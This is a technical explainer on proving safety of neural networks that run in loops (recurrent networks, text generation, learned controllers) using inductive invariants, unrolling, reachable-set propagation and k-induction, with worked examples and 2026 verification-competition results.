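# Inductive invariants for recurrent networks, autoregressive generation and closed-loop learned controllers

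## Loops, reachable states and inductive invariants

An inductive invariant of a repeating process is a set of states that contains every state the process can start in and that no single step can leave. Checking only the starting states and one step from each state in the set proves that the process stays in the set however long it runs. Computer scientists developed the idea for loops in ordinary programs. It matters for neural networks that run inside a loop. A recurrent network carries a memory from one input to the next. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and takes its own output back in as input. A learned controller steers a physical system, measures the result and steers again.

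The method for programs goes back to Floyd (1967) and Hoare (1969). In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd attached a proposition to each connection in a flowchart and argued by induction on the number of commands executed. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare gave a rule for loops: if an assertion holds before the loop and the loop body preserves it, it holds after any number of passes. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, find assertions, but no loop invariants, in a 1949 talk by Alan Turing. Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with r holding what is left and q counting the subtractions. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so the equation x = r + y·q holds however many passes the loop makes. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, so the equation makes q the quotient and r the remainder.

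### One pass through a network

A feedforward network needs no invariant because it has no loop. The input passes through each layer once, so computing the output takes a fixed number of additions, multiplications and activation functions. (The activation function in most of what follows is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).) Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the usual claim about such a network f as ∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), meaning that every input satisfying P gives an output satisfying Q. The claim covers infinitely many inputs, but the computation has the same finite length for all of them, so one finite formula describes it.

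A network verifier is a program that checks claims of this form by searching for a counterexample, an input that meets P but whose output breaks Q. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer, usually because time runs out. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, give the example of a network with two hidden neurons and the claim that inputs of at most 5 always give outputs below 20. The input 4 gives 4, which satisfies the claim, but the input −10 gives 20, so a verifier would return −10 as a counterexample. The general problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and linear conditions, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

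In practice the tools do much better than the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but trusting a proof requires trusting the verifier that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking its counterexample (α,β-CROWN gave one). The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its authors built with the coding agent Claude Code, gave no such answers.

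ACAS Xu, one of the competition's problem sets, covers a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. One of its standard properties is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in 2026, but each result applies only to a single pass through a network. The results don't establish whether two aircraft stay apart, because that depends on where the first advisory takes the aircraft, what the network advises from there, and so on throughout the encounter.

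### States, steps and what the system can reach

To reason about "and so on" one needs a description of the whole loop. A transition system consists of a set of states, a set of initial states, and a rule giving the possible next states of each state. There may be several next states, since an outside input or a random draw can decide between them. Here is a system small enough to work out by hand:

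x' = ReLU(y), y' = ReLU(x)/2, with x and y both starting anywhere in [0, 1].

A prime marks the value after the step. The step is a tiny feedforward network with two inputs and two outputs, and its outputs become its next inputs. From (1, 1) the system moves to (1, 1/2), then (1/2, 1/2), then (1/2, 1/4), and the values keep shrinking.

The reachable set contains all states the system can enter from its initial states, in a given number of steps or in any number. After one step, x can be anything in [0, 1] and y anything in [0, 1/2]. After two steps both lie in [0, 1/2], and after 2k steps both lie in [0, 1/2ᵏ]. All these boxes are inside the starting square, so the set reachable in any number of steps is the starting square itself. But with more neurons, the exact reachable set usually has far too many faces to write down.

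A safety property requires that a bad state is never reached, such as one with x > 1. A liveness property requires that a good state is eventually reached, such as one with x ≤ 0.01. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both more generally, in terms of whole runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has a continuation that satisfies it. The paper proves that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. This is a good reason to treat the two separately, since their proofs look quite different.

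Safety is where invariants do their work. Liveness calls for a quantity that runs down. Floyd proved termination by finding an expression that decreases at every step and takes its values in a set with no infinite decreasing sequence, such as the non-negative integers. In the example both variables halve every two steps, so after 14 steps x is at most 1/128, which is below 0.01. The number of steps left out of those 14 is a quantity of Floyd's kind. A decreasing real number would not do in its place: starting from (1, 1), x halves every two steps and never equals 0. (In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic with ordinary rounding it does equal 0, after 300 steps, because by then the halves are too small to represent. The gap between real numbers and computed ones comes up again below.)

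### Three obligations

Take the states with x > 1 as bad. To prove that the example never enters one, choose a set of states I and establish:

- initiation: every initial state is in I;
- consecution: if a state is in I, so is every possible next state;
- exclusion: no bad state is in I.

Jacoby and colleagues set out the same three conditions. The names "initiation" and "consecution" are older. In *Understanding IC3*, a paper on a hardware verification algorithm, Bradley takes them from a textbook by Manna and Pnueli. If I satisfies initiation and consecution, it is an inductive invariant. By induction on the number of steps, every reachable state is then in I, and by exclusion none of them is bad.

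The obvious choice for I is the claim itself, x ≤ 1. It satisfies initiation and exclusion but not consecution, because the state x = 0, y = 5 satisfies x ≤ 1 and its next state has x' = 5. The system never reaches a state with y = 5, but the induction step assumes only x ≤ 1 about the state before it, which doesn't rule out y = 5. The proof therefore fails even though the claim is true. *Incremental, Inductive Model Checking* (Bradley, 2013) makes the general point that a failed induction does not imply that the property is false.

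We can fix the proof by strengthening the claim. Let I be the set of states where x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1. From any state in I, x' = ReLU(y) ≤ 1 and y' = ReLU(x)/2 ≤ 1/2, so the next state is also in I, which completes the proof. The stronger claim is easier to prove because, although we must show more about the next state, we can also assume more about the current one. Another remedy is k-induction, which assumes the claim for several consecutive steps instead of just one.

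Neither half of this invariant is inductive alone. The bound y ≤ 1 fails from x = 10, y = 0, which leads to y' = 5. Two programs from Bradley show why this matters when searching for invariants. Both start at x = y = 1, and the aim is to prove that y ≥ 1 always holds. In the first, each step adds 1 to x and the old x to y, so one can prove x ≥ 0 by itself and then use it to prove y ≥ 1. In the second, each step replaces both variables by their sum, and neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is inductive alone, but their conjunction is. The ReLU example is like the second program. It can help to assume the target while testing a helper fact. Every step from a state with x ≤ 1 preserves y ≤ 1, so a search that encounters the state with y = 5 and looks for a bound to exclude it can find y ≤ 1. But Bradley also gives a version with three variables, updated in a ring, where the natural single-variable helpers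 fail even this weaker test.

The table puts several candidate sets through the three obligations, with a state that breaks the condition wherever one fails.

| Candidate set | Contains the initial states | Closed under a step | Excludes x > 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x ≤ 1 | yes | no: (0, 5) goes to (5, 0) | yes |
| y ≤ 1 | yes | no: (10, 0) goes to (0, 5) | no: (10, 0) |
| x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 3 | yes | yes | no: (2, 0) |
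| x ≤ 1/2 and y ≤ 1/2 | no: (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 | yes | yes | yes |

A property is true if it holds in every reachable state, inductive if it passes initiation and consecution, and strong enough if it excludes the bad states. These three conditions are easy to confuse. The bound x ≤ 1 is true and strong enough but not inductive. The bounds x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 3 are true and inductive but too weak to exclude x > 1. Every inductive property is true, but the converse fails. Usage of the word "invariant" also varies in the literature. Bradley applies it to any property that holds in all reachable states, while Jacoby and colleagues reserve it for properties that also pass consecution.

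If a safety property is true, some set of states is an inductive invariant that proves it. The reachable set is one, because it contains the initial states, no step leaves it, and it has no bad states. It is also the smallest such invariant. The largest is the set of all states from which no bad state is reachable. Every invariant that proves the property contains the smallest and is contained in the largest. In the example, these are the square [0, 1] × [0, 1] and the region x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1. The difficulty is describing a suitable set in a form that a person or a program can find and check, and no algorithm can do this for every system.

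The difficulty of the search also depends on the gap between the reachable states and the bad states. Suppose the search covers only sets of the form x ≤ a, y ≤ b. Initiation requires a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1. Consecution requires b ≤ a (because x' can be as large as b) and a/2 ≤ b (because y' can be as large as a/2). Exclusion requires a ≤ 1. The only solution is a = b = 1. If the bad states began at x > 1.1 instead, any a from 1 to 1.1 would work, with any b from 1 to a.

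### Checking the step with a network verifier

Consecution is a claim about one step, and one step of a loop built from networks is a feedforward computation, so a network verifier can check it. In the example, the input condition is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, and the output condition puts the same bounds on x' and y'. The lower bounds are included because verifiers normally work on bounded regions, and the resulting square is also inductive. If the user enters 0 ≤ y ≤ 10 instead, the verifier can return a state such as (0, 5), which helps the user find the missing bound.

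The cersyve problems in the 2026 competition are checks of this kind on learned controllers. Each of the twelve networks combines a control policy, the dynamics of the controlled system and a second network that marks out a candidate set of safe states. The verifier must check whether, for all states in a bounded region, the marked set respects the safety constraint and no step leaves it. States have between two and six dimensions. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all twelve problems, six by proof and six by counterexample. The networks are small, with one to four thousand parameters each, and someone had to supply the candidate sets before verification.

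Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while deployed networks use floating-point numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a guarantee proved for the real-valued network therefore need not hold for the one that runs. They cite Jia and Rinard's algorithm, which searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties already proved over the reals. The competition organisers met the same problem with counterexamples so close to a boundary that whether they were valid depended on the software evaluating them. In 2026 they specified the exact software versions for the check.

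A small error at every step of a loop could add up without limit, but an invariant with some slack rules this out. Suppose each computed value in the example may be off by as much as ε. Consecution for the set x ≤ a, y ≤ b now requires b + ε ≤ a and a/2 + ε ≤ b. If the bad states are those with x > 1, no choice of a and b works, because a start at y = 1 can now produce x' = 1 + ε, which makes the claim false. If the bad states are those with x > 1.1, the choice a = 1.1 and b = 1.05 works for all time and for every error up to 0.05. The proof allows each step to start from anywhere in the set, so it already accounts for any error left by earlier steps.

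### Memory, plant and text as states

In a recurrent network the state is the hidden state, the vector of numbers that the network keeps in memory between inputs. With one hidden layer the step is

h' = f(W·u + H·h + b),

where h is the memory, u the new input, W and H are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants and f is the activation function. The memory starts at 0. Each permitted input u gives a possible next state, so a proof has to cover every sequence of permitted inputs. Jacoby and colleagues use a toy network with a single memory cell, h' = ReLU(h + u), and inputs between −3 and 3. On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 the cell takes the values 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. No bound of the form h ≤ c is inductive here, because from h = c the input 3 leads to c + 3. This time no strengthening will help, since a run of 3s really does push the memory past any bound. What one can do is make the time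 step t part of the state, starting at t = 1 and rising by 1 at each step. Then h ≤ 3(t − 1) is inductive. It bounds the memory at any given step and gives no single bound for all steps.

With a learned controller the state is that of the physical system, which engineers call the plant: positions, speeds, angles, whatever the equations of motion need. The step is s' = g(s, π(s), w), where π is the controller, g gives the plant's response and w stands for disturbances such as wind. The controller may well be a plain feedforward network with no memory. The loop closes through the plant, since what the controller does now changes what it measures next. (If the controller does have a memory, the state is the pair of plant state and memory.)

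The plant usually moves continuously and is described by differential equations, so an invariant checked only at the moments when the controller acts may not hold between them. The function g is also only a model of the plant. In another of the 2026 problem sets, on a controller for a quadrotor drone moving in a plane, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the verifier doesn't have to handle trigonometric functions. A proof about that system carries over to the original equations only with a bound on the approximation error, which can be included in w.

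Autoregressive generation produces text by adding each new token to the input for the next. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus every token generated so far. The initial states are the permitted prompts, and each step appends one token. If the model always takes the most likely token, there is one possible next state, barring ties. If it samples, there is one for every token to which the sampling rule gives a positive probability. Generation ends when the model produces a special end token. To represent this as an endless run, we can repeat the final state forever, following Alpern and Schneider's convention for terminating programs.

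A bad state might be a text that contains a certain password, or one that closes a bracket it never opened. The bracket case depends on the history of the run, which a controller or a recurrent network would need an extra state variable to track. The text records its own history, so every safety property in Alpern and Schneider's broad sense can be expressed as a set of bad states. But the text also gets longer with every token, and a set like "x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1" requires a fixed list of variables.

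## Unrolling the loop and tracking reachable sets for a fixed number of steps

A loop that runs for a fixed number of steps can do without an invariant. Copy its body once per step, feed each copy's output into the next, and the result is a feedforward network that a network verifier can check. This is unrolling. For a recurrent network with the step h' = f(W·u + H·h + b) and a memory that starts at 0, the memory after the inputs u₁, u₂ and u₃ is

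h₃ = f(W·u₃ + H·f(W·u₂ + H·f(W·u₁ + b) + b) + b),

which contains no loop.

Bounded model checking applies the same idea to any transition system. It introduces variables for the states s₀ to sₖ and looks for values such that s₀ is an initial state, each later state can follow the one before it, and at least one state is bad. A solution is a run that reaches a bad state. If there is no solution, the system is safe for k steps but may still reach a bad state at step k + 1.

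### What the copies cost

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, unrolled a recurrent ReLU network that acts as an agent in an environment. They translated the network, the environment and the property into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its input. The properties they checked require either that a condition holds after exactly k steps, or that a goal is reached within k steps and a second condition holds until then. Reaching a goal by a deadline is a safety property rather than a liveness property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because nothing that happens later can make up for a missed deadline.

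With n memory units, unrolling for t steps produces t·n units, which is (t − 1)·n more than the original network has. That is only linear growth, but each ReLU may be on or off, so there can be up to 2 to the power t·n combinations, and in the worst case the verifier's work grows exponentially too. The closed loop of Akintunde and colleagues grew faster still. Their algorithm adds a fresh unrolling of the agent's whole history at every step. Each unrolling has one layer per observation, and each layer also carries the observations that are still waiting their turn, so the number of variables in their experiments grows as the cube of the number of steps. (Reusing the memory values from the previous step would bring this back to linear growth.)

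The experiments used a pendulum and an agent with 16 memory units, trained to keep the pendulum upright by pushing left or right. They tested whether the pendulum could be more than an angle ε to the left of vertical after a given number of steps, up to eight. For three steps and ε = π/70 (about 0.045 radians), the tool found a run that starts upright and at rest, in which the agent keeps pushing left until the angle is −0.046. The experiments also compared two ways of unrolling the network that compute the same function. One carries each raw observation (two numbers) forward until the network needs it, and the other multiplies all observations by the input weights at the start and carries the results (16 numbers each). At eight steps, the first gave 4,970 variables and took about 0.7 seconds to solve, while the second gave 11,130 variables and took between 4 and 12 minutes.

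Eight steps of a 16-unit network is a short horizon. Jacoby and colleagues built RnnVerify to look for invariants instead of unrolling the network. Another approach keeps the fixed horizon but gives the solver only part of the run at a time.

### Pushing a set through the loop

Set propagation starts from the set of initial states, repeatedly computes the set of all states reachable one step later, and compares each set with the bad states. It needs a way of describing sets that still works after each step. Boxes are simple but imprecise. The exact reachable set of a ReLU network is a union of flat-sided pieces, and the number of pieces can double at every "unstable" ReLU, meaning one whose input may be either positive or negative.

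A star set describes one convex piece. As Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, define it, it has a centre c, basis vectors v₁ to vₘ and a condition on the coefficients, and it contains all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where the coefficients satisfy Cα ≤ d.

The starting square of the earlier example (x' = ReLU(y), y' = ReLU(x)/2) is a star with centre (1/2, 1/2), basis vectors (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), and both coefficients between −1 and 1. A linear map changes the centre and the basis vectors but not the constraints. Neither ReLU receives a negative input on this square, so the step is linear there. The centre moves to (1/2, 1/4) and the basis vectors become (0, 1/4) and (1/2, 0). The new star is exactly the set of states reachable in one step, and each starting point has the same coefficients as the state it leads to.

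An unstable ReLU can be handled exactly or approximately. Suppose its input z lies between −1 and 1. The exact method splits the star into one part where z ≥ 0 and the output is z, and another where z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. N unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2^N stars. The approximate method keeps a single star and adds a new coefficient r for the output, with the constraints r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ (z + 1)/2. These constraints describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU, along with points the network can never produce. Pal and Johnson extended NNV, a star-based tool, to audio classifiers with long short-term memory, a recurrent design in which learned gates control what the memory keeps.

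A hybrid zonotope can hold all the pieces in one object. (An ordinary zonotope is a star whose coefficients range independently over [−1, 1].) Its points have the form

c + G₁ξ + G₂β, where A₁ξ + A₂β = b.

Each entry of ξ ranges over [−1, 1], and each entry of β is either −1 or 1. Each choice of β gives one convex piece, so 20 binary entries can describe about a million pieces. For an unstable ReLU, one binary entry selects either the flat or the sloping part of the graph.

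*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to analyze loops in which one recurrent network models the plant and another is the controller. The method computes the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ) of a starting state and the state at time t. Restricting x₁ to the initial states and reading off xₜ gives the forward reachable set. Restricting xₜ to the bad states and reading off x₁ gives the backward reachable set, which contains every starting state that leads to a bad state at time t. Each layer takes input from the layer below it and from its own memory, and both depend on the same starting state. Treating these inputs as independent would add impossible combinations, so the method keeps the constraints they share.

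Zhang and Xu compute exact sets without building the unrolled network. But each unstable ReLU still adds four continuous entries, one binary entry and three equations, and these accumulate over the steps. Checking whether a set contains a bad state then means solving a mixed-integer program, which still takes exponential time in the worst case. To limit this, Zhang and Xu cap the number of binary entries. They rank all unstable ReLUs across layers and steps by the area of their triangles, which is −l·u/2 for an input between l and u, and replace those with the smallest areas by their triangles. Their main test has two carts joined by springs and dampers, 12 memory units in total and five time points 0.1 seconds apart. The number of unstable ReLUs rises from 3 at the second time point to 9 at the fifth, so nine binary entries are enough for exact sets. With a limit of two, the sets are visibly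 larger. The test shows that the method works but not yet that it scales, and its results apply only to a network trained to imitate the carts.

### How the errors add up

A single memory cell is enough to show what triangles do over many steps. Take

h' = 2·ReLU(h + 1/2) − 2·ReLU(h − 1/2) − 1,

with h starting anywhere in [−1, 1]. Between −1/2 and 1/2 the step doubles h. Above that range it returns 1 and below it −1, so the cell never leaves [−1, 1].

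If we bound each ReLU separately, starting from h in [−1, 1], the first lies in [0, 3/2] and the second in [0, 1/2], so h' lies in [−2, 2]. The bound doubles at every step because this calculation ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same h. Triangle relaxations keep part of this dependence. They turn a bound of a into a + 1/(4a), which grows much more slowly but still without limit.

| Steps | True bound on the size of h | Bound with triangles | Bound with separate intervals |
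| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.92 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.50 | 1,024 |

If the bad states are those with h > 2, the triangle relaxation proves safety for five steps. It fails at the sixth because the set it computes then includes states with h > 2 that the cell cannot reach at that step.

Splitting one ReLU into its two cases fixes this. If h ≤ −1/2, both ReLUs output 0 and h' = −1. If h ≥ −1/2, the first ReLU is exactly h + 1/2, and h' stays between −1 and 1 even with the triangle relaxation for the second. The bound is exact again, but there are now two small problems to solve instead of one. In a real network, the difficulty is choosing which of many ReLUs to split, since each split can double the work.

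Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, choose which unstable units to split by estimating how much each contributes to the network's output. They keep the top five and split the earliest first, because an error made early passes through every later step. They try to prove that small changes to a sequence cannot change its classification. They increase the permitted change in increments of 0.001 until the method without splitting fails, then test whether splitting succeeds at that size. On image sequences with 64 ReLU memory units, it succeeded for 32 of 50 samples at 8 steps, 26 at 12 steps, and 12 at both 24 and 32 steps. With tanh, a smooth activation function, the count fell from 30 at 8 steps to 4 at 32. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to the fixed budget of splits, which removes a smaller share of the error in a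 longer sequence. The counts show how often splitting helps but not how much, since a success may extend the proof by only one increment.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends branch-and-bound, the usual method for single networks, to the whole loop of a learned controller. Its program, CLIPPER, joins the controller and the equations of motion into one graph covering every step and computes linear bounds through it. If the bounds are tight enough to decide the check, CLIPPER stops. Otherwise it splits the problem and repeats. It can split on the sign of a neuron's input or on the range of a state variable at any step, including intermediate ones. CLIPPER first tries starting each step from a plain box, which takes less computation but loses the dependence between variables. It carries that dependence across steps only where the check fails. In a comparison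 on two benchmarks with equal numbers of splits, allowing splits at intermediate steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set.

CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 benchmark instances, against 8 for the best earlier tool, CORA. Only six of the ten are proofs that the specification holds. In the other four the specification fails, and "solved" means that the program computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER was between 3.5 and 1,000 times faster than two older tools that rely on mixed-integer programs, on the instances those tools support.

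### Results from the 2026 competition

These benchmarks come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems. Its 2026 report on learned controllers (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*) covers 12 benchmarks with 23 instances, and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The controllers are feedforward networks with at most a thousand neurons. Most plants evolve in continuous time, so the tools also compute sets that cover the time between control actions. The table combines all four tools' results.

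| Benchmark | Time covered | Control steps | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 50 | proof |
| TORA (cart with a rotating arm), stay in a box | 20 s | 20 | proof |
| TORA, reach a goal, two controllers | 5 s | 10 | two proofs |
| Unicycle | 10 s | 50 | proof |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 10 s | 10 | three proofs, five counterexamples |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | 20 | proof |
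| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | 20 | proof |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | 0.4 s | 20 | counterexample |
| Airplane | 2 s | 20 | counterexample |
| Attitude control | 3 s | 30 | proof |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 50 | proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | open |
| Navigation, two controllers | 6 s | 30 | two proofs |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | 500 | proof for a smaller initial set only |

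That makes 14 proofs and 7 counterexamples, with cart-pole and spacecraft docking unsettled. On spacecraft docking, CORA's computed sets grew rapidly, although its simulated runs looked stable. Cart-pole has by far the most control steps, and the organisers suspect that the high control frequency makes the tools' sets too large. CORA proved the cart-pole property after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension.

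The VerticalCAS proofs cover only part of the specification, which allows the pilot to choose among several accelerations at each step. The tools used a fixed rule instead, always taking either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The counterexamples still refute the full specification, since one bad choice is enough to violate it.

Results depend heavily on small differences between tools and set-ups. CORA proved the quadrotor property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, and JuliaReach proved the property only for an initial set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions. Changing how the controller is trained can help verification more than using a better verifier. On the navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds for a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2 seconds for one trained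 on sets of states instead of single states.

Whether a property holds can even depend on how time is modelled. The tools proved the single-pendulum property for continuous motion with a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. immrax, which assumes that the controller acts continuously, found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues, who replaced continuous motion with straight-line steps of 0.05 seconds, also list the property as false. All three results could be correct because they describe different systems, so a proof for one system does not establish the property for another.

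### When a bounded result covers all time

Checking k steps can disprove a safety property by finding a counterexample, but it can't prove that the property holds after step k. The cruise-control result, for example, covers only the five seconds after the car ahead starts braking. If a task ends by itself, a long enough horizon would be sufficient. In VerticalCAS, the encounter starts 25 seconds before the aircraft meet, so 25 steps would cover it, but the specification stops after 10. No fixed number of steps is enough for a controller that has to balance a pole indefinitely.

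Sometimes the computed sets prove safety for all time. Let R₀ contain the initial states, and let each later set Rᵢ₊₁ contain every possible next state of the states in Rᵢ. If Rₖ lies inside the union U of R₀ to Rₖ₋₁, then U is an inductive invariant. Initiation holds because R₀ contains the initial states. Consecution holds because every state in U belongs to some Rᵢ with i at most k − 1, so its next states are in Rᵢ₊₁. That set is either one of the sets that make up U or Rₖ, which lies inside U by assumption. If U also contains no bad state, the property holds at every step.

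This closure test does not require exact sets. In the two-variable example, the set after one step is [0, 1] × [0, 1/2], which lies inside the starting square, so the test succeeds immediately and returns the square as the invariant. For the memory cell above, one split per step gives [−1, 1] again, so the test also succeeds. With unsplit triangles, every interval is larger than the one before, so the test never succeeds. Accumulated error is therefore a bigger problem here than in a bounded proof, which only requires the sets to avoid the bad states until the horizon.

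The sets must also describe the whole state. The states xₜ in Zhang and Xu's method leave out the two networks' memories, so finding a set of xₜ inside an earlier one doesn't show that the earlier sets cover all later states, because the same x with a different memory may lead somewhere new. The test would have to run on pairs of x and memory. If the state includes a clock that only counts up, no later set falls inside an earlier one, so the clock has to be left out or treated separately. If the plant moves continuously and the controller has no memory, one can run the test at the moments when the controller acts, provided that the sets for the times in between also avoid the bad states. Checking whether a set lies inside a union of others can take a lot of computation. Finding one earlier set that contains it is simpler and still sufficient.

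Some work already aims to verify properties beyond a fixed number of steps. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio) gives a complete method for bounded properties of agents run by recurrent networks. It also gives an algorithm for unbounded properties that is sound, meaning its proofs are correct, but may fail to find a proof. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) extends both kinds of verification to systems of several agents and to properties in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing what happens over time.

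Even when reachable sets are computed exactly, a new set may never fall inside the earlier ones. Take x' = x/2 with x starting in [0.9, 1]. The next sets are [0.45, 0.5], [0.225, 0.25] and so on, each disjoint from all the earlier ones. The test therefore fails at every step, even though no state ever exceeds 1. It succeeds after one step if we start from the larger set [0, 1], because the next set, [0, 0.5], lies inside it. But choosing that larger set amounts to guessing the invariant.

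## k-induction for learned controllers

k-induction keeps the original claim instead of guessing a larger set. To prove that a claim P holds in every reachable state, one establishes:

- the base case: P holds in the first k states of every run;
- the step case: if P holds in any k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

The k states in the step case may start anywhere, including at states the system never enters. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. The base case is a bounded check like those in the previous section, and the step case is the same kind of check without the requirement to begin at an initial state. A network verifier can handle both by working on copies of the loop body. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, described the method for digital circuits. (They count from 0, so their "depth 2" is k =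 3 here.)

In the two-variable example (x' = ReLU(y), y' = ReLU(x)/2, starting in the unit square), the claim x ≤ 1 can't be proved with k = 1 because states like (0, 5) satisfy it but their successors don't. It can be proved with k = 2. In the base case, x starts at 1 or less, and after one step it equals the initial y, which is also at most 1. For the induction step, suppose two consecutive states satisfy x ≤ 1. In the next state, x equals half of ReLU(x) from the first state, so it is at most 1/2. The state (0, 5) is no longer a counterexample because its successor, (5, 0), violates x ≤ 1, so the pair doesn't meet the assumption.

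When a k-induction proof succeeds, the states from which P holds now and for the next k − 1 steps form an ordinary inductive invariant. The base case shows that the initial states are in this set. No step leaves the set, because P already holds in the next k − 1 states and the step case proves it for the one after them. In the example with k = 2, the set is x ≤ 1 and ReLU(y) ≤ 1, the invariant found by hand earlier. The user therefore doesn't have to write the invariant down, but its description contains k − 1 copies of the loop body.

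### Claims that fail for every k

k-induction can fail for every k even when a simple inductive invariant proves the claim. Suppose x starts at 0 and follows the update x' = 1.01x, so x stays at 0 and the claim x ≤ 1 is true. The step case must also cover runs that start at 1.01^−(k−1). The first k values of such a run satisfy the claim, but the last of them is exactly 1 and the next value is 1.01, so the step case fails. Raising k only moves the start of this counterexample closer to 0. The set x ≤ 0 is an inductive invariant that proves the claim.

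In a finite system, the step case can fail for every k only if there is a loop. Suppose an unreachable state satisfies P and has two possible next states, itself and a bad state. A run can stay there for k states before moving to the bad state, so the step case fails for every k. Sheeran and colleagues exclude such runs by requiring all the states in the step case to be different. This is sound because the shortest run from an initial state to a bad one never visits a state twice. It also makes the method complete for a system with N states, because once k reaches N, no run can contain k + 1 different states.

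Real-valued states have no such N. In the 1.01 example the states are all different, so the restriction removes nothing. De Moura, Rueß and Sorea (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking and Induction*, give a similar example with integers, where x starts at 0, each step adds 2 and the claim is x ≠ 3. They prove that the method is complete exactly when the runs allowed by the restriction have a maximum length. A deployed controller has finitely many states because it computes in floating-point numbers, but this helps little in practice. In 32-bit arithmetic the 1.01 example needs a k of about 10,000, the number of steps x takes to reach 1 from the smallest value that a step still changes after rounding.

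The k required depends little on the number of states. Sheeran and colleagues verified a 1,000-bit Johnson counter, a circuit that enters only 2,000 of its 2^1000 states, with k = 3 in 44 seconds. An 11-bit counter needed k = 3 with one pipeline stage, 7 with two and 11 with three. Requiring all states in a path to differ also enlarges the formula by one inequality for each pair of states.

When the step case fails, one can also add facts that rule out unreachable states, as *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) recommends for ordinary programs. De Moura and colleagues derive these facts from the failed runs. They assume that the states where those runs begin are unreachable, add this to the claim and try again. For the two-variable example with k = 1, the failed runs begin at states with x ≤ 1 and y > 1. The strengthened claim is therefore x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, which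 is inductive. For the 1.01 example, the first round gives x ≤ 1/1.01, the second gives x ≤ 1/1.01², and no round reaches x ≤ 0.

### whiRL and three controllers for computer systems

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduced whiRL, a tool that does bounded checks on learned controllers by passing copies of the network to the verifier Marabou. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. At each k, the tool searches for a violation and then for a proof. If it finds neither, it raises k. Both papers study the same three controllers. Aurora (48 neurons) sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, Pensieve (384 neurons) selects the resolution for the next few seconds of a video stream, and DeepRM (20 neurons) schedules jobs on a computing cluster.

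Aurora's state is its network's input, which consists of three statistics for each of the last ten rate changes. Each step drops the oldest three numbers and appends three new ones. This overlap makes verification easier, because five consecutive states have 150 entries but only 42 separate numbers. whiRL does not model the internet connection in detail, so its model allows some runs that could not happen. A proof still holds for the real system, but a counterexample may be one of these impossible runs.

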